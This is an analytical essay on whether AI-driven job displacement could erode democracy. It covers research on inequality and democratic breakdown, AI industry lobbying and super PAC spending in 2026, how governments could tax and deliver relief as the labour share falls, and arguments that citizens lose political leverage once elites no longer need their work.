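In *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, Ansell and Samuels (2018) reached the opposite conclusion to Rau and Stokes. They set out to test the common argument that most voters in an unequal country would gain by taxing the rich, so as inequality grows, the rich have more to lose and more reason to restrict voting, censor the press or bring judges under their control.

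Ansell and Samuels think the rich seldom need to attack democracy. Wealthy people often helped write democratic constitutions and made sure they protected property. A dictator can seize a fortune, while a democracy with independent courts usually cannot. Elected governments, even left-wing ones, also need private investment and hold taxes down to keep it. Accountants and lobbyists can protect a fortune for a small part of its value, so attacking democracy is a poor investment.

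Ansell and Samuels tested whether higher inequality led to lower democracy ratings five years later. They compared each country with itself, using data on more than 100 countries from 1960 onwards, three ratings of democracy, and measures of income, land and wealth inequality. Higher inequality generally did not lead to lower ratings. A seven-point rise in the income Gini was associated with a fall of about 0.15 points on the 21-point scale of Polity, a long-running rating of governments, which was not statistically significant. Among richer countries alone, the fall was about 0.25 points and was statistically significant in some versions of the analysis, but Ansell and Samuels treat such scattered results as chance.

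Ansell and Samuels disagree with Rau and Stokes partly because the two studies measured different things. Ansell and Samuels looked for small changes in average ratings over half a century, during much of which coups were the main danger, while Rau and Stokes looked for power grabs by elected leaders in a period when these had become common. The studies also concern different people. Ansell and Samuels explain why the rich would leave democracy alone, but poorer voters could still elect a leader who attacked it.

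Mass displacement might also give the rich more reason to oppose democracy. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that democracy survives when elites lose more by repressing people than by tolerating them, and Ansell and Samuels build on this idea. Elites currently lose little through tolerance. They would lose much more if half the population had no wages and voted for heavy taxes on the owners of AI, though how far governments could tax those owners is uncertain. Ansell and Samuels also argue that large landowners have had the strongest reasons to oppose democracy, because they cannot threaten to take their land abroad. Data centres are also hard to move, although the software running in them is not.

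### How rarely rich, old democracies have failed

Research on complete breakdown, when a democracy stops being one, is more reassuring than research on erosion. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) uses data reaching back to the nineteenth century to estimate each democracy's yearly risk of breakdown from its income, growth, years of democracy and other characteristics. For the United States in 2018, the estimated risk of falling below Polity's threshold for democracy was 0.04%. Estimates using three other ratings of democracy ranged from almost zero to 0.6%. Germany's estimated risk in 1932 was 115 times the American figure.

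Treisman also found no significant link between inequality and breakdown. If anything, more unequal democracies were slightly less likely to fail. No democracy had ever failed with an income per head above about $26,000, or after more than 52 years, except through foreign occupation. The United States had an income per head of $55,000 and, by Polity's count, 218 years of democracy.

Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, reached a similar conclusion from 235 spells of democracy between 1920 and 2019. For an average democracy in the early twenty-first century, the chance of lasting another twenty years rises steeply with income per head:

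| Income per head | Chance of surviving twenty years |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | Slightly more than a third |
| $5,000 | 60% |
| $10,000 | 75% |
| $20,000 | 97% |

They also examined the countries that backslid between 2000 and 2019. Democracy did not break down in 22 of them, more than two-thirds of the total. They acknowledge earlier research in which more than two-thirds of backsliding democracies eventually broke down, so the breakdown rate depends heavily on how researchers define backsliding and how long they follow each country.

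These findings are compatible with Rau and Stokes's, because a country can spend nine years with weakened courts and a harassed press and still hold elections that the government can lose. Inequality may raise the risk of this damage without raising the risk of complete breakdown, at least in rich countries.

But this safety record is short, because few countries have been both rich and democratic, and most of those only since the Second World War. When an event never occurs in a set of observations, statisticians can estimate its highest plausible risk by dividing three by the number of observations. For example, if there were no failures in 800 country-years, the risk could be as high as 0.4% a year, nearly ten times Treisman's Polity estimate for the United States.

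Both studies also measure wealth by average income. Political scientist Sheri Berman (2026), in *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise*, points out that the postwar scholars who first linked wealth to democracy thought wealth protected it because economic development created a large middle class, reduced inequality and let poorer people expect their children to do better. They thought these conditions made voters moderate. Germany before 1933 was rich and highly educated for its time, but its old hierarchies had survived, and many of its elites never accepted democracy. Berman argues that wealth in the United States today no longer produces the conditions that used to make it protective.

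This objection matters more for AI than for most earlier economic changes. If AI doubled output while displacing much of the middle class, average income would rise sharply. Treisman's model would then predict a lower risk of democratic breakdown than before, because it treats both high income and fast growth as protective. On Berman's account, however, the country would have lost what had kept its democracy stable.

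### The United States since Treisman's estimate

The United States has since provided an imperfect test of these reassuring estimates. In 2020, Polity stopped classing the country as a democracy. If that decision was correct, the United States had experienced an event that had a probability of 1 in 2,500 under the model, but Treisman rejected the decision as inconsistent with Polity's own rules.

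Nord and colleagues describe a much larger decline in 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term. V-Dem stopped classing the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for over fifty years. Liberal democracies have effective checks on the president and equal protection of rights as well as fair elections. On V-Dem's scale, American democracy is back at its 1965 level. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest point in over a century, and freedom of expression fell to its lowest in sixty years. Nord and colleagues call the speed of the decline unprecedented in modern history.

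They also found that elections remained sound "for now". V-Dem still classifies the United States as a democracy, and the country held midterm elections in November 2026, so the breakdown that Treisman considered almost impossible has not happened. But the country's wealth and long experience of democracy did not protect the checks on presidential power, which supports Rau and Stokes's finding that old democracies can erode as easily as young ones.

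V-Dem's ratings depend on the judgement of experts, who may rate a president they dislike more harshly. Some political scientists doubt that such ratings track change reliably. A single case also cannot show that inequality caused the decline. American incomes were very unequal for decades before 2025, so inequality alone cannot explain the timing of the decline.

### When unequal societies elect a power-seeking leader

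Inequality can make voters more tolerant of leaders who undermine democracy. People who feel left behind lose confidence in courts, legislatures and elections, so a leader who attacks these institutions can claim they were already corrupt. Inequality also tends to divide voters into hostile camps, and people who believe the other party would ruin the country may forgive their own party for breaking the rules.

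Rau and Stokes tested how much this hostility matters by taking pairs of country-years, one eroding and one not, and measuring how often a model gave the eroding one the higher risk. Guessing would be right half the time. A model that used only the year and the level of political hostility was right 83% of the time, and adding the Gini coefficient raised this to 88%. Polarisation therefore seems to be part of how inequality leads to erosion, but inequality still predicts erosion after accounting for polarisation.

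Leaders who come to power like this sometimes help the people who elected them. Some left-wing leaders have reduced inequality, and Rau and Stokes note that even right-wing leaders, such as Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Narendra Modi in India, have favoured more generous spending than rival right-wing parties. Such policies may make these leaders harder to remove. A leader who gave displaced workers a monthly payment while taking control of the courts might be very popular.

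Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* describes how inequality caused by AI might weaken democracies. In a recession, voters worry about a shrinking economy, but in this scenario they would be angry about being shut out of a booming one while a small elite grew rich. Ansell and Samuels argue that great wealth usually has little effect on voters because they hardly see it. AI fortunes may be more visible because the companies and their founders are famous.

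But anger at inequality need not favour a strongman. Voters could elect an ordinary party that promises to tax AI companies or slow them down, and Free Systems suggests they may stop the AI boom altogether. Voters can also change their minds. In 2022 Brazilians voted out a president who had attacked their institutions, and in 2023 Poles voted out a government that had weakened their democracy. Both countries still had elections that the opposition could win, unlike Germany after Hitler took power.

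### When the owners of AI capture the state

The rich could also gain control over policy without anyone attacking courts or elections. In regulatory capture, for example, an industry gains so much influence over the officials who are supposed to regulate it that they serve its interests instead. Ansell and Samuels's finding fits this possibility. If the wealthy can get what they want from a democracy, they have no reason to weaken its formal institutions, and the country's democracy ratings will not fall. Cross-country statistics based on those ratings would therefore largely miss capture.

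*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, a preprint from May 2026, gives a reason to expect capture by the AI industry in particular. Training and running AI requires huge investments in data centres and other fixed assets, which concentrates capital in a few firms. These firms then have more to lose from an unfavourable rule, and so more reason to influence the people who write it. The preprint concludes that AI's combined effects on labour and capital may strain democracy unless governments gradually adopt new policies.

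*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) takes the argument much further, describing an extreme scenario that it presents as unlikely. Governments that are desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals give AI companies their own lenient legal regime. This helps the companies buy firms in other industries, such as energy and logistics, and governments bring them into national security work. Eventually much of the economy depends on a few suppliers, who can punish a firm or even a whole country by cutting off access. The scenario also depends on rivals being unable to catch up cheaply, because otherwise customers who were cut off could easily switch to another supplier.

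The AI industry is trying to influence American politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, their executives and their investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. Some of these groups are super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and others do not have to name their donors. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the super PACs funded by backers of OpenAI and the investment firm a16z wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them.

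Lobbying, or paying people to influence officials directly, costs less and attracts less attention. The figures below come from Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which reports the Financial Times's findings.

| Who paid for federal lobbying | Period in 2026 | Amount |
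|---|---|---|
| Eleven technology companies and their trade associations | January–March | $20 million |
| Google | January–June | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January–June | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | January–June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January–June | $2.22 million |
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million |

Google and Microsoft spent about as much on lobbying as in earlier years, while OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled it. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone now spends more than Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that lobbying by the major AI companies jumped again in the third quarter, as both parties criticised the industry and regulation became more likely.

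These sums are still small compared with what older industries spend. Ansell and Samuels cite an estimate that the American financial sector spent about $2 billion on lobbying and federal campaigns in 2015 and 2016.

The spending also had mixed results. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) tracked the two largest AI super PAC networks for The Intercept. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, and Public First, which wants more, together spent $50.7 million in the party primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate for Congress in New York, Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI. Bores lost, but thought the spending had drawn attention to the issue.

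After that, the networks became more cautious. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to competitive races in the general election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost in November, as did their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina.

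So far, the industry has tried to buy influence in elections and often failed. Funding is not the only reason candidates lose, and 2026 may simply have been a bad year for Republicans. But the results fit the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's 2011 argument that business usually gets its way on technical questions that voters ignore and loses that advantage when they start paying attention. Displacement would make AI one of the issues voters cared about most, which should make it harder for the industry to capture policy openly. The danger would then lie in the details of procurement contracts, tax rules and safety standards, which few voters follow even when they are angry.

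Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, see governments as complicit in the industry's interference in regulation. A government that relies on AI companies for growth, tax revenue and defence may do what they want without being lobbied. That dependence would deepen as AI replaced more workers, and it would continue whoever won elections.

Public anger and capture can also reinforce each other. If the established parties all took money from AI companies and declined to act on job losses, outsiders could gain support, as they did in Weimar Germany. An outsider who then won might break the companies' influence or use the companies to stay in power.

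Automation has widened inequality before. Researchers have linked inequality to democratic backsliding, but the link is still disputed and the inequality they studied had other causes, so applying it to automation is an extrapolation. The claim that AI companies could capture the state is also an extrapolation, from industries that have captured regulators on a smaller scale. The idea that AI owners could hold a state so firmly that voters could not take it back is speculative.

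## Can governments afford and deliver enough relief?

A government that fears angry voters, riots or widening inequality can tax the people who gain from machines and pay the people who lose their work. In the fiscal pathway, this remedy fails because displacement shrinks the wages that governments tax just as more people claim benefits. The state then has to borrow, find other taxes or cut spending. Spending cuts can do political damage that the job losses alone might not have done.

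A government can also have the money and choose not to pay, or pay so slowly that people lose their homes before the first payment arrives.

### How much public money comes from work

Taxes on work bring in around half of all tax revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries (OECD, *How much tax do workers pay?*, 2025). In the European Union, they brought in 51.5% of tax revenue in 2024, while taxes on consumption brought in 26.8% and taxes on capital 21.6% (European Commission, 2026).

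Governments tax work mainly through social security contributions and personal income tax, which supplied 25.5% and 23.7% of OECD tax revenue in 2023, compared with 11.9% from corporate income tax (OECD, *Revenue Statistics 2025*, 2025). Personal income tax also falls on pensions, investments and the self-employed, but employees' pay was its largest source in all 29 countries for which the OECD (2025) could separate these incomes. In 15 of them, it provided between 60% and 80% of the total. In Italy, pensioners and people on benefits pay almost 30% of income tax and would keep paying it if companies stopped hiring, but the state funds many of their pensions with contributions from people in work.

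Governments have recently come to rely even more on taxing work. Tax revenue in the OECD reached a record 34.1% of national income in 2024, mainly because of labour taxes (OECD, 2025). The tax wedge is the share of a worker's cost to the employer that goes to the government, minus any cash benefits the family receives. The OECD (2026) found that it was at its highest since 2018, and it averages 35.1% for a single worker (Regfollower, 2026). If a company replaces that worker with software, the government loses the whole wedge and recovers only the tax it can collect on the extra profit.

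### What happens if the labour share halves

Suppose a country's output is 100 and its labour share is 60%. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. Wages bring in 18 and capital income brings in 6, so revenue is 24. If the labour share falls to 30% while output stays at 100, wages bring in 9 and capital income brings in 10.5, so revenue falls to 19.5. Revenue falls because half of the wages have become capital income, which the government taxes at half the rate. Output would have to grow by about 23% to restore the lost revenue.

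That growth would pay for the same services as before, but not for extra relief. Suppose the labour share fell because half the workers lost their jobs, and the government replaced 60% of the 30 they used to earn. Relief would then cost 18, and total spending would rise from 24 to 42.

| Output | Revenue at the old tax rates | Tax rate on capital that would pay for services and relief |
|---|---|---|
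| 100 | 19.5 | 47% |
| 123 | 24.0 | 36% |
| 150 | 29.3 | 27% |
| 200 | 39.0 | 17% |

Without growth, the government has to triple its tax rate on capital to pay for relief. If output doubles, raising the rate from 15% to 17% is enough. Whether governments can afford relief therefore depends mostly on how much growth comes with the displacement.

The table overstates how much growth would help, because it holds the cost of services and relief constant while the country gets richer. Nurses and teachers would expect their pay to keep up, and displaced people might compare their payments with what everyone else has. But the table also leaves out taxes on consumption, which supply almost a third of OECD revenue and would shrink more slowly than taxes on wages, since people on benefits also spend money.

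At the pace of the American decline between 1987 and 2019, a fall of 30 points would take about a century, so governments could adjust their taxes along the way. A fiscal crisis is more likely if the same fall takes only a few years.

Governments can borrow to cover a temporary gap. Each year, debt as a share of output changes by roughly the government's shortfall before interest, plus the existing debt multiplied by the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate. If debt is 100% of output, the shortfall before interest is 4.5% of output, interest is 4% and growth is 2%, debt rises by about 6.5 points. With growth of 8%, it rises by only half a point. Borrowing could therefore work where AI brings fast growth, provided interest rates do not rise as well, but it would be dangerous in a country that loses jobs without getting the growth.

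*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a computer model of an economy where machines take over most tasks. In the model, a government that promised everyone an income ran up debt without limit when it taxed incomes at 15%, but stayed solvent when it taxed them at 30%.

### What governments could tax instead

If wages shrink, governments could tax the remaining wages more heavily. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate that the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is L ÷ (1 + eL), where L is the labour share and e measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If e is 0.5, so that a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5%, the limit is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and under 5% when it is 5%.

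OECD governments now collect about 17% of output in taxes on work, and in principle they could still collect that much after a large fall in the labour share. But if the labour share were 30%, they would need an average tax of 57% on all wages, which would make people even more expensive to employ relative to machines.

Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend shifting towards taxes on consumption. A constant tax on spending falls on all purchasing power, whether it came from wages or shares. At a rate of 25%, someone with 125 to spend buys 100 of goods and pays 25 in tax. Taxing the ordinary return on investment, by contrast, makes investing less attractive and slows the growth that is supposed to fund relief. To raise all its current revenue from consumption, the United States would need a rate of about 37.5%. The highest standard rate of value-added tax in the European Union is Hungary's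 27%, and Hungary has other taxes too.

This plan has a political weakness. An owner of AI companies who reinvests nearly everything pays very little consumption tax for decades. In theory the delay does not matter, because someone will eventually spend the fortune and pay the tax, but until then the owner can use it to influence politics. Korinek and Lockwood accept a tax on ordinary investment returns as a second-best option if evasion or other practical problems limit consumption taxes. They also favour heavier taxes on rents, which are profits beyond what was needed to attract the investment. Taxing rents does not discourage investment, but rents are hard to distinguish from fair rewards for risky bets.

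Governments could also hold shares in AI companies through a public fund, which would earn more just when wage taxes bring in less. If AI disappoints, the state loses little because people still have jobs. But the government has to buy the shares before they become expensive, while displacement is still only a possibility.

Much of the public debate is about token taxes. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one, and AI companies charge customers by the number of tokens they use. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose adding a percentage to the bill. Cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts from outside. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the model itself. The proposal does not settle how to tax people who run AI on their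 own computers.

Wossnig lists several similar proposals from American politicians and executives. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, included a token tax in a plan to help displaced workers. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search engine DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10% surcharge, roughly the rate of employers' payroll taxes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, floated a 3% levy on revenue from model use. Critics reply that AI companies decide what counts as a token, and that prices per token have fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge per token would soon be either crushing or trivial. Charging a percentage of the bill avoids these problems, but amounts to a sales tax on AI.

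Irwin and colleagues argue that taxing AI would stop companies from choosing software over people merely to save tax. But they follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting AI that businesses use, because a tax on tools raises the cost of everything made with them. A company that replaced its call centre with a chatbot would pay none of this tax. The tax would raise money from people who use AI at home, but do little to slow displacement or collect from the companies that cause it.

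Governments have changed their main taxes before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, mentions modern income taxes in the early twentieth century and value-added taxes later. Governments adopted each in response to a major shift in the economy, but sometimes late.

### Countries that own no AI companies

Most countries would buy AI from abroad, so part of the profit would never enter their tax systems. Wossnig's model includes a country like Britain, where foreign companies own the AI. Wossnig assumes that the margin these companies charge above running costs comes to about 13% of the country's output every year. The money leaves as licence fees, which local firms deduct as a business cost, so corporate tax captures little of it.

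| Tax in the simulated country | Revenue (% of output) | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| None on AI or robots | 0 | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI revenue tax together | 5.2 | 48% |

A robot tax is easy to collect because robots have to be where the work is, but most of the lasting profit comes from the AI. If AI goes untaxed and its foreign owners use their fees to buy local companies, they end up with more than two-thirds of the country's capital. If they instead spend all the fees on goods to take home, they own none of the capital, but the country's output ends up roughly a quarter lower because less money is left to invest there.

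In the model, when a country owns AI companies, as the United States does, the profits stay in the country and widen its wealth gap, but a wealth tax can reach them because the owners live there.

A heavy tax on capital could drive some of it abroad, but in Wossnig's simulation a 5% wealth tax left more than nine-tenths of household wealth in the country. The simulation assumes that each percentage point of wealth tax moves about 2% of that wealth abroad, based on studies of how the rich respond to such taxes. But those studies looked at modest taxes, and a government paying for mass relief might need much higher ones. AI companies could also respond to taxes by offering less in the country. When Wossnig allowed for this, output fell by about a fifth and revenue was 5% to 25% lower, though revenue still grew as the tax rate rose. Wossnig limited how much damage the tax could do in any one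 period, so a larger loss is possible. The 13% margin is also an assumption. AI companies have yet to earn steady profits, and competition could shrink the margin without any tax.

Foreign governments may be a bigger obstacle to these taxes than capital flight. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on the revenue of large digital companies the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A country that relies on American or Chinese AI would have to consider the risk of similar threats, and perhaps of losing access to the AI. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the countries where AI companies are based might block a token tax.

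They also argue that token taxes would be fairer to poorer countries, since each government would collect the tax where people use the AI rather than where the AI company is based. This would help countries whose residents use a lot of AI, but not countries that lose export jobs to AI used abroad. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the bank uses the AI in the United States, and any tax goes to the American government.

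### The temptation to seize capital

A government that cannot raise enough from its regular taxes might impose a single unexpected tax on existing wealth. In theory, this is very efficient because people cannot undo investments they have already made. Korinek and Lockwood rule it out as a practical policy because it amounts to expropriation, and investors would expect a government that had done it once to do it again.

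Lukyanov and Ly (2026) conclude in *Taxing Capital to Protect It* that a higher ordinary tax on capital can make seizure less likely. Suppose an investment earns 100 and a ruler could seize whatever is left after tax, but a reputation for keeping promises is worth 80 to the ruler because it attracts future investors. With a 15% tax, 85 is left, so the ruler gains by seizing it. With a 25% tax, only 75 is left, so the ruler does better by leaving it alone, and investors keep 75 instead of losing everything.

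Lukyanov and Ly prove that raising the tax on capital and cutting the tax on wages by the same amount makes seizure less likely, as long as the tax on wages is low enough that raising it would still bring in more money. Investment can rise too, if investors' extra security outweighs their lower return. But the ordinary tax money has to go into a budget that the ruler cannot raid, because collecting it earlier gives no protection if the ruler controls the treasury.

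Lukyanov and Ly do not discuss AI, but the capital they describe is hard to move, as data centres are. If their argument is right, moderate early taxes would be safer for AI companies as well as for displaced workers. Companies that fight every tax could make a later seizure more likely.

### What relief and cuts do to politics

The best modern evidence on benefit cuts comes from Britain, where real spending per person on welfare and social protection fell by about 16% after 2010. The rules were national, but places with more people on benefits lost more. The estimated loss per working-age adult ranged from £177 a year in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool, a poor seaside town.

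In a 2019 study, the economist Thiemo Fetzer used these differences to compare places and individuals before and after the cuts. He estimated that average exposure to the cuts raised the vote share of the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, by 3.5 to 11.9 percentage points. People who lost housing benefit because they had a spare bedroom became more likely to support the party. Leave won the 2016 referendum by less than four points, so Fetzer concluded that Britain might have voted to stay without the benefit cuts.

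The link to the referendum is less certain than the link to the party, because it depends on how closely support for the party matched the vote to leave. The places with the largest cuts had also lost the most industry, and their residents might eventually have turned against the European Union even without the cuts. But Fetzer found that benefits had offset a widening income gap between more and less educated people until the cuts ended this in 2010. Relief may therefore keep economic losses from becoming a political grievance until the government takes it away.

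The British pattern, like Germany's in the early 1930s, fits a wider European one. The economists Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth studied Europe from 1919 to 2008 and found that riots, demonstrations and strikes became more common as governments cut spending, while tax rises had little effect. If that still holds, a government short of money takes less political risk by raising taxes than by cutting relief.

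Greece is the closest modern test of the whole fiscal pathway. In 2010 its government could no longer borrow from private investors, and it cut pensions, wages and benefits in return for loans from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund. Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party, went from 0.3% of the vote in 2009 to 7% in 2012. It never came near power, it lost all its seats in 2019, and in 2020 a court convicted its leaders of running a criminal organisation. Greek democracy survived one of the worst peacetime fiscal crises in any rich country since 1945. But Greece had lenders who wanted to rescue it, and if displacement damaged many countries' finances at once, fewer countries could rescue others.

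There is also evidence that generous relief can make people more patriotic. In *New Deal, New Patriots*, Caprettini and Voth studied the relief, public works and farm support that President Roosevelt began in 1933. During the Second World War, Americans who had benefited from this spending bought more war bonds, volunteered more and won more medals as soldiers. Volunteering in the areas that benefited had not been unusually high in the First World War.

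More patriotic places might have received more money, so Caprettini and Voth used drought and congressional committee membership as instrumental variables. Areas received more farm support if they had droughts or if their members of Congress sat on the relevant committees, and both factors also predicted more bond buying, volunteering and medals. The combined evidence is stronger than drought alone because drought could have sent young men into the army simply by ruining their farms, while committee membership could not.

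Public spending can win support for any government, elected or not, so such loyalty does not necessarily help democracy. In a separate study, Nico Voigtländer and Voth found that opposition to Hitler fell faster in 1934 where his government was building motorways.

### Getting the money to people

In the spring of 2020 the pandemic closed much of the economy within weeks, putting more strain on benefit systems than any earlier recession had. In the United States, about six million people claimed unemployment benefits in a single week, when the previous record was under 700,000. Congress created emergency benefits, but the states had to deliver them. The Labor Department's inspector general found that states took an average of 38 days to first pay self-employed people and others outside the normal system, and 50 days to begin paying people who had used up their ordinary benefits.

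Many people did not manage to apply for unemployment benefits. In April 2020 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed people who had lost work. For every ten who had applied, three or four had tried and failed to get through, and two more had not tried because it seemed too difficult.

Old computers also affected how much people received. Many states could not quickly calculate a percentage of each person's past wages, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits. Economists estimated that more than two-thirds of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned at work. Rushed payments attracted criminals. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated fraud in the unemployment programmes at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of everything they paid out.

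Britain coped better because it already had national systems. Its main benefit for people on low incomes ran online, the department in charge moved about 10,000 staff to processing claims, and around nine in ten new claimants received their money on time, though that meant about five weeks after applying. The tax authority paid up to 80% of the wages of employees whose firms had no work for them, starting within about a month because employers already sent it their payroll records. But the National Audit Office found that as many as 2.9 million people did not qualify for help with lost earnings, including some who had just changed jobs.

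AI would probably displace workers more slowly than a lockdown would, giving governments longer to prepare. But the people affected might be harder to reach. Paying wages through an employer cannot help people without one, and unemployment insurance usually requires a recent work record. Only about 28% of unemployed Americans received unemployment insurance in 2019. Graduates who cannot find a first job, the group AI seems to have affected most so far, often lack the required work record.

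Governments might use software to handle a flood of claims, which has gone badly before. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an automated system that selected people to investigate, and drove many of them into debt. The cabinet resigned over this in January 2021, but the prime minister's party won the election two months later. A failure that ruins some families may not change how most people vote, though it would be harder to ignore if a large part of the population lived on benefits.

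### What parliaments are discussing

Legislators are paying more attention to AI and work, but very little of it goes to relief. Chueri and Törnberg found that the share of speeches about AI dealing with work rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in early 2026. Compensation remained a tiny part of what speakers proposed, even though the category included unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income.

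Speakers who described AI as a threat mostly wanted regulation, while those who described it as an opportunity mostly wanted investment. Governing parties leaned towards opportunity and opposition parties towards threat, even after accounting for ideology. Parties of all kinds supported training at similar rates, probably because it can mean either helping displaced workers or supplying companies with skilled staff.

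Speeches are an imperfect guide to what governments would do. Governments pay existing unemployment benefits without anyone mentioning AI, and the study looked only at speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies. It also counted taxes on robots as regulation, so the figures do not show how often legislators discussed paying for relief. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that compensation is rarely discussed because no large, settled group has yet lost out to AI. If so, legislators will probably take it up only after such a group exists, when revenue from wage taxes is already falling and shares in AI companies are no longer cheap. They would then be designing relief in a hurry, as the United States did in 2020.

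After past job losses, governments have struggled to pay for relief and deliver it on time, and cuts have helped extremist and anti-establishment parties. The claim that AI would shrink tax revenue enough to force such cuts is an extrapolation, and the idea that a rich state could collapse because it cannot tax AI is speculative.

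## Did ordinary people gain political power because elites needed them?

A government that can afford generous relief may still choose not to pay it. Voters can insist on relief today, but some economists and AI researchers think they can do so only because elites have long depended on everyone else to work, pay taxes and fight. On this view, democracy depends on that leverage, and citizens who stop being economically useful will sooner or later lose their political power.

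Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the origins of democracy, distinguish two kinds of political power. De jure power is the power that political rules give a group, such as the right to govern after winning an election. De facto power is what a group can do to others by force or disruption, regardless of the rules. Mass displacement would leave people with their votes, which are de jure power, but it would reduce the de facto power they could use if someone ignored or cancelled those votes.

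Ordinary people can have de facto power because elites need them or because elites fear them, and writers on AI often don't distinguish the two. Striking train drivers have power because the trains stop, whereas a hungry crowd can frighten a government that has no use for it. Replacing the drivers with machines would end the need but not, by itself, the fear, so it matters whether people won the vote because elites needed them or because elites feared them.

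### How people could lose power without anyone seizing it

The best-known version of the leverage argument is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people tolerably well. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but it also happens because no economy or state has ever been able to run without human workers and officials. Because that dependence has never ended, its effect is easy to underestimate.

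In the economy, the argument goes like this:

- Companies replace workers with AI because competitors who do so have lower costs. They can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, and they owe it no minimum wage or social security contributions.
- People stop training for occupations that they expect machines to take over, which gives companies another reason to use machines.
- Wages shrink as a share of income. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and most of them get their money by working. As they have less to spend, companies have less reason to make what people want.
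- Strikes and boycotts stop working, because companies no longer depend on the strikers' labour or the boycotters' money.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments, perhaps better than today, but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the severe one, machines outbid them for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is very rich.

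Governments depend on people for tax revenue, for soldiers and police, and for officials and judges. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, rulers would have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them, as already seems to happen in some oil-funded states. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government avoids harming the population it recruits them from. Replacing them with machines would remove both restraints. Laws that AI systems drafted and interpreted might also become too complicated for citizens to challenge. Elections could continue while fewer and fewer real decisions depended on them.

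This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company or country that kept people in charge would lose ground to rivals that did not. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that taxing AI and sharing out the money would give the state new power over the people who received it.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the co-authors, put the historical claim more bluntly in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that democracy spread because countries that educated and freed their citizens had stronger economies and better armies. Historians and economists have studied the causes of democracy for decades, so we can check this part of the argument against evidence.

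### Why a rich elite would give poor people the vote

In nineteenth-century Europe, parliaments of rich men gave the vote to poorer men, who could then tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that this was the only promise of redistribution people would believe from an elite facing possible revolution. The elite could offer money, but people expected the payments to stop once the danger passed. The vote gave poorer men the power to make them continue.

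Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* gives the simplest version of the calculation. Suppose national income is 100, of which the elite takes 60 and the citizens share 40. If a revolt would destroy half the economy and leave the remaining 50 to the citizens, they would gain 10 by revolting. In general, citizens gain from a revolt when the elite's share of income (here 60%) is larger than the share of the economy the revolt would destroy (here 50%). If a revolt destroyed 70%, the citizens would end up with 30, which is less than the 40 they already have.

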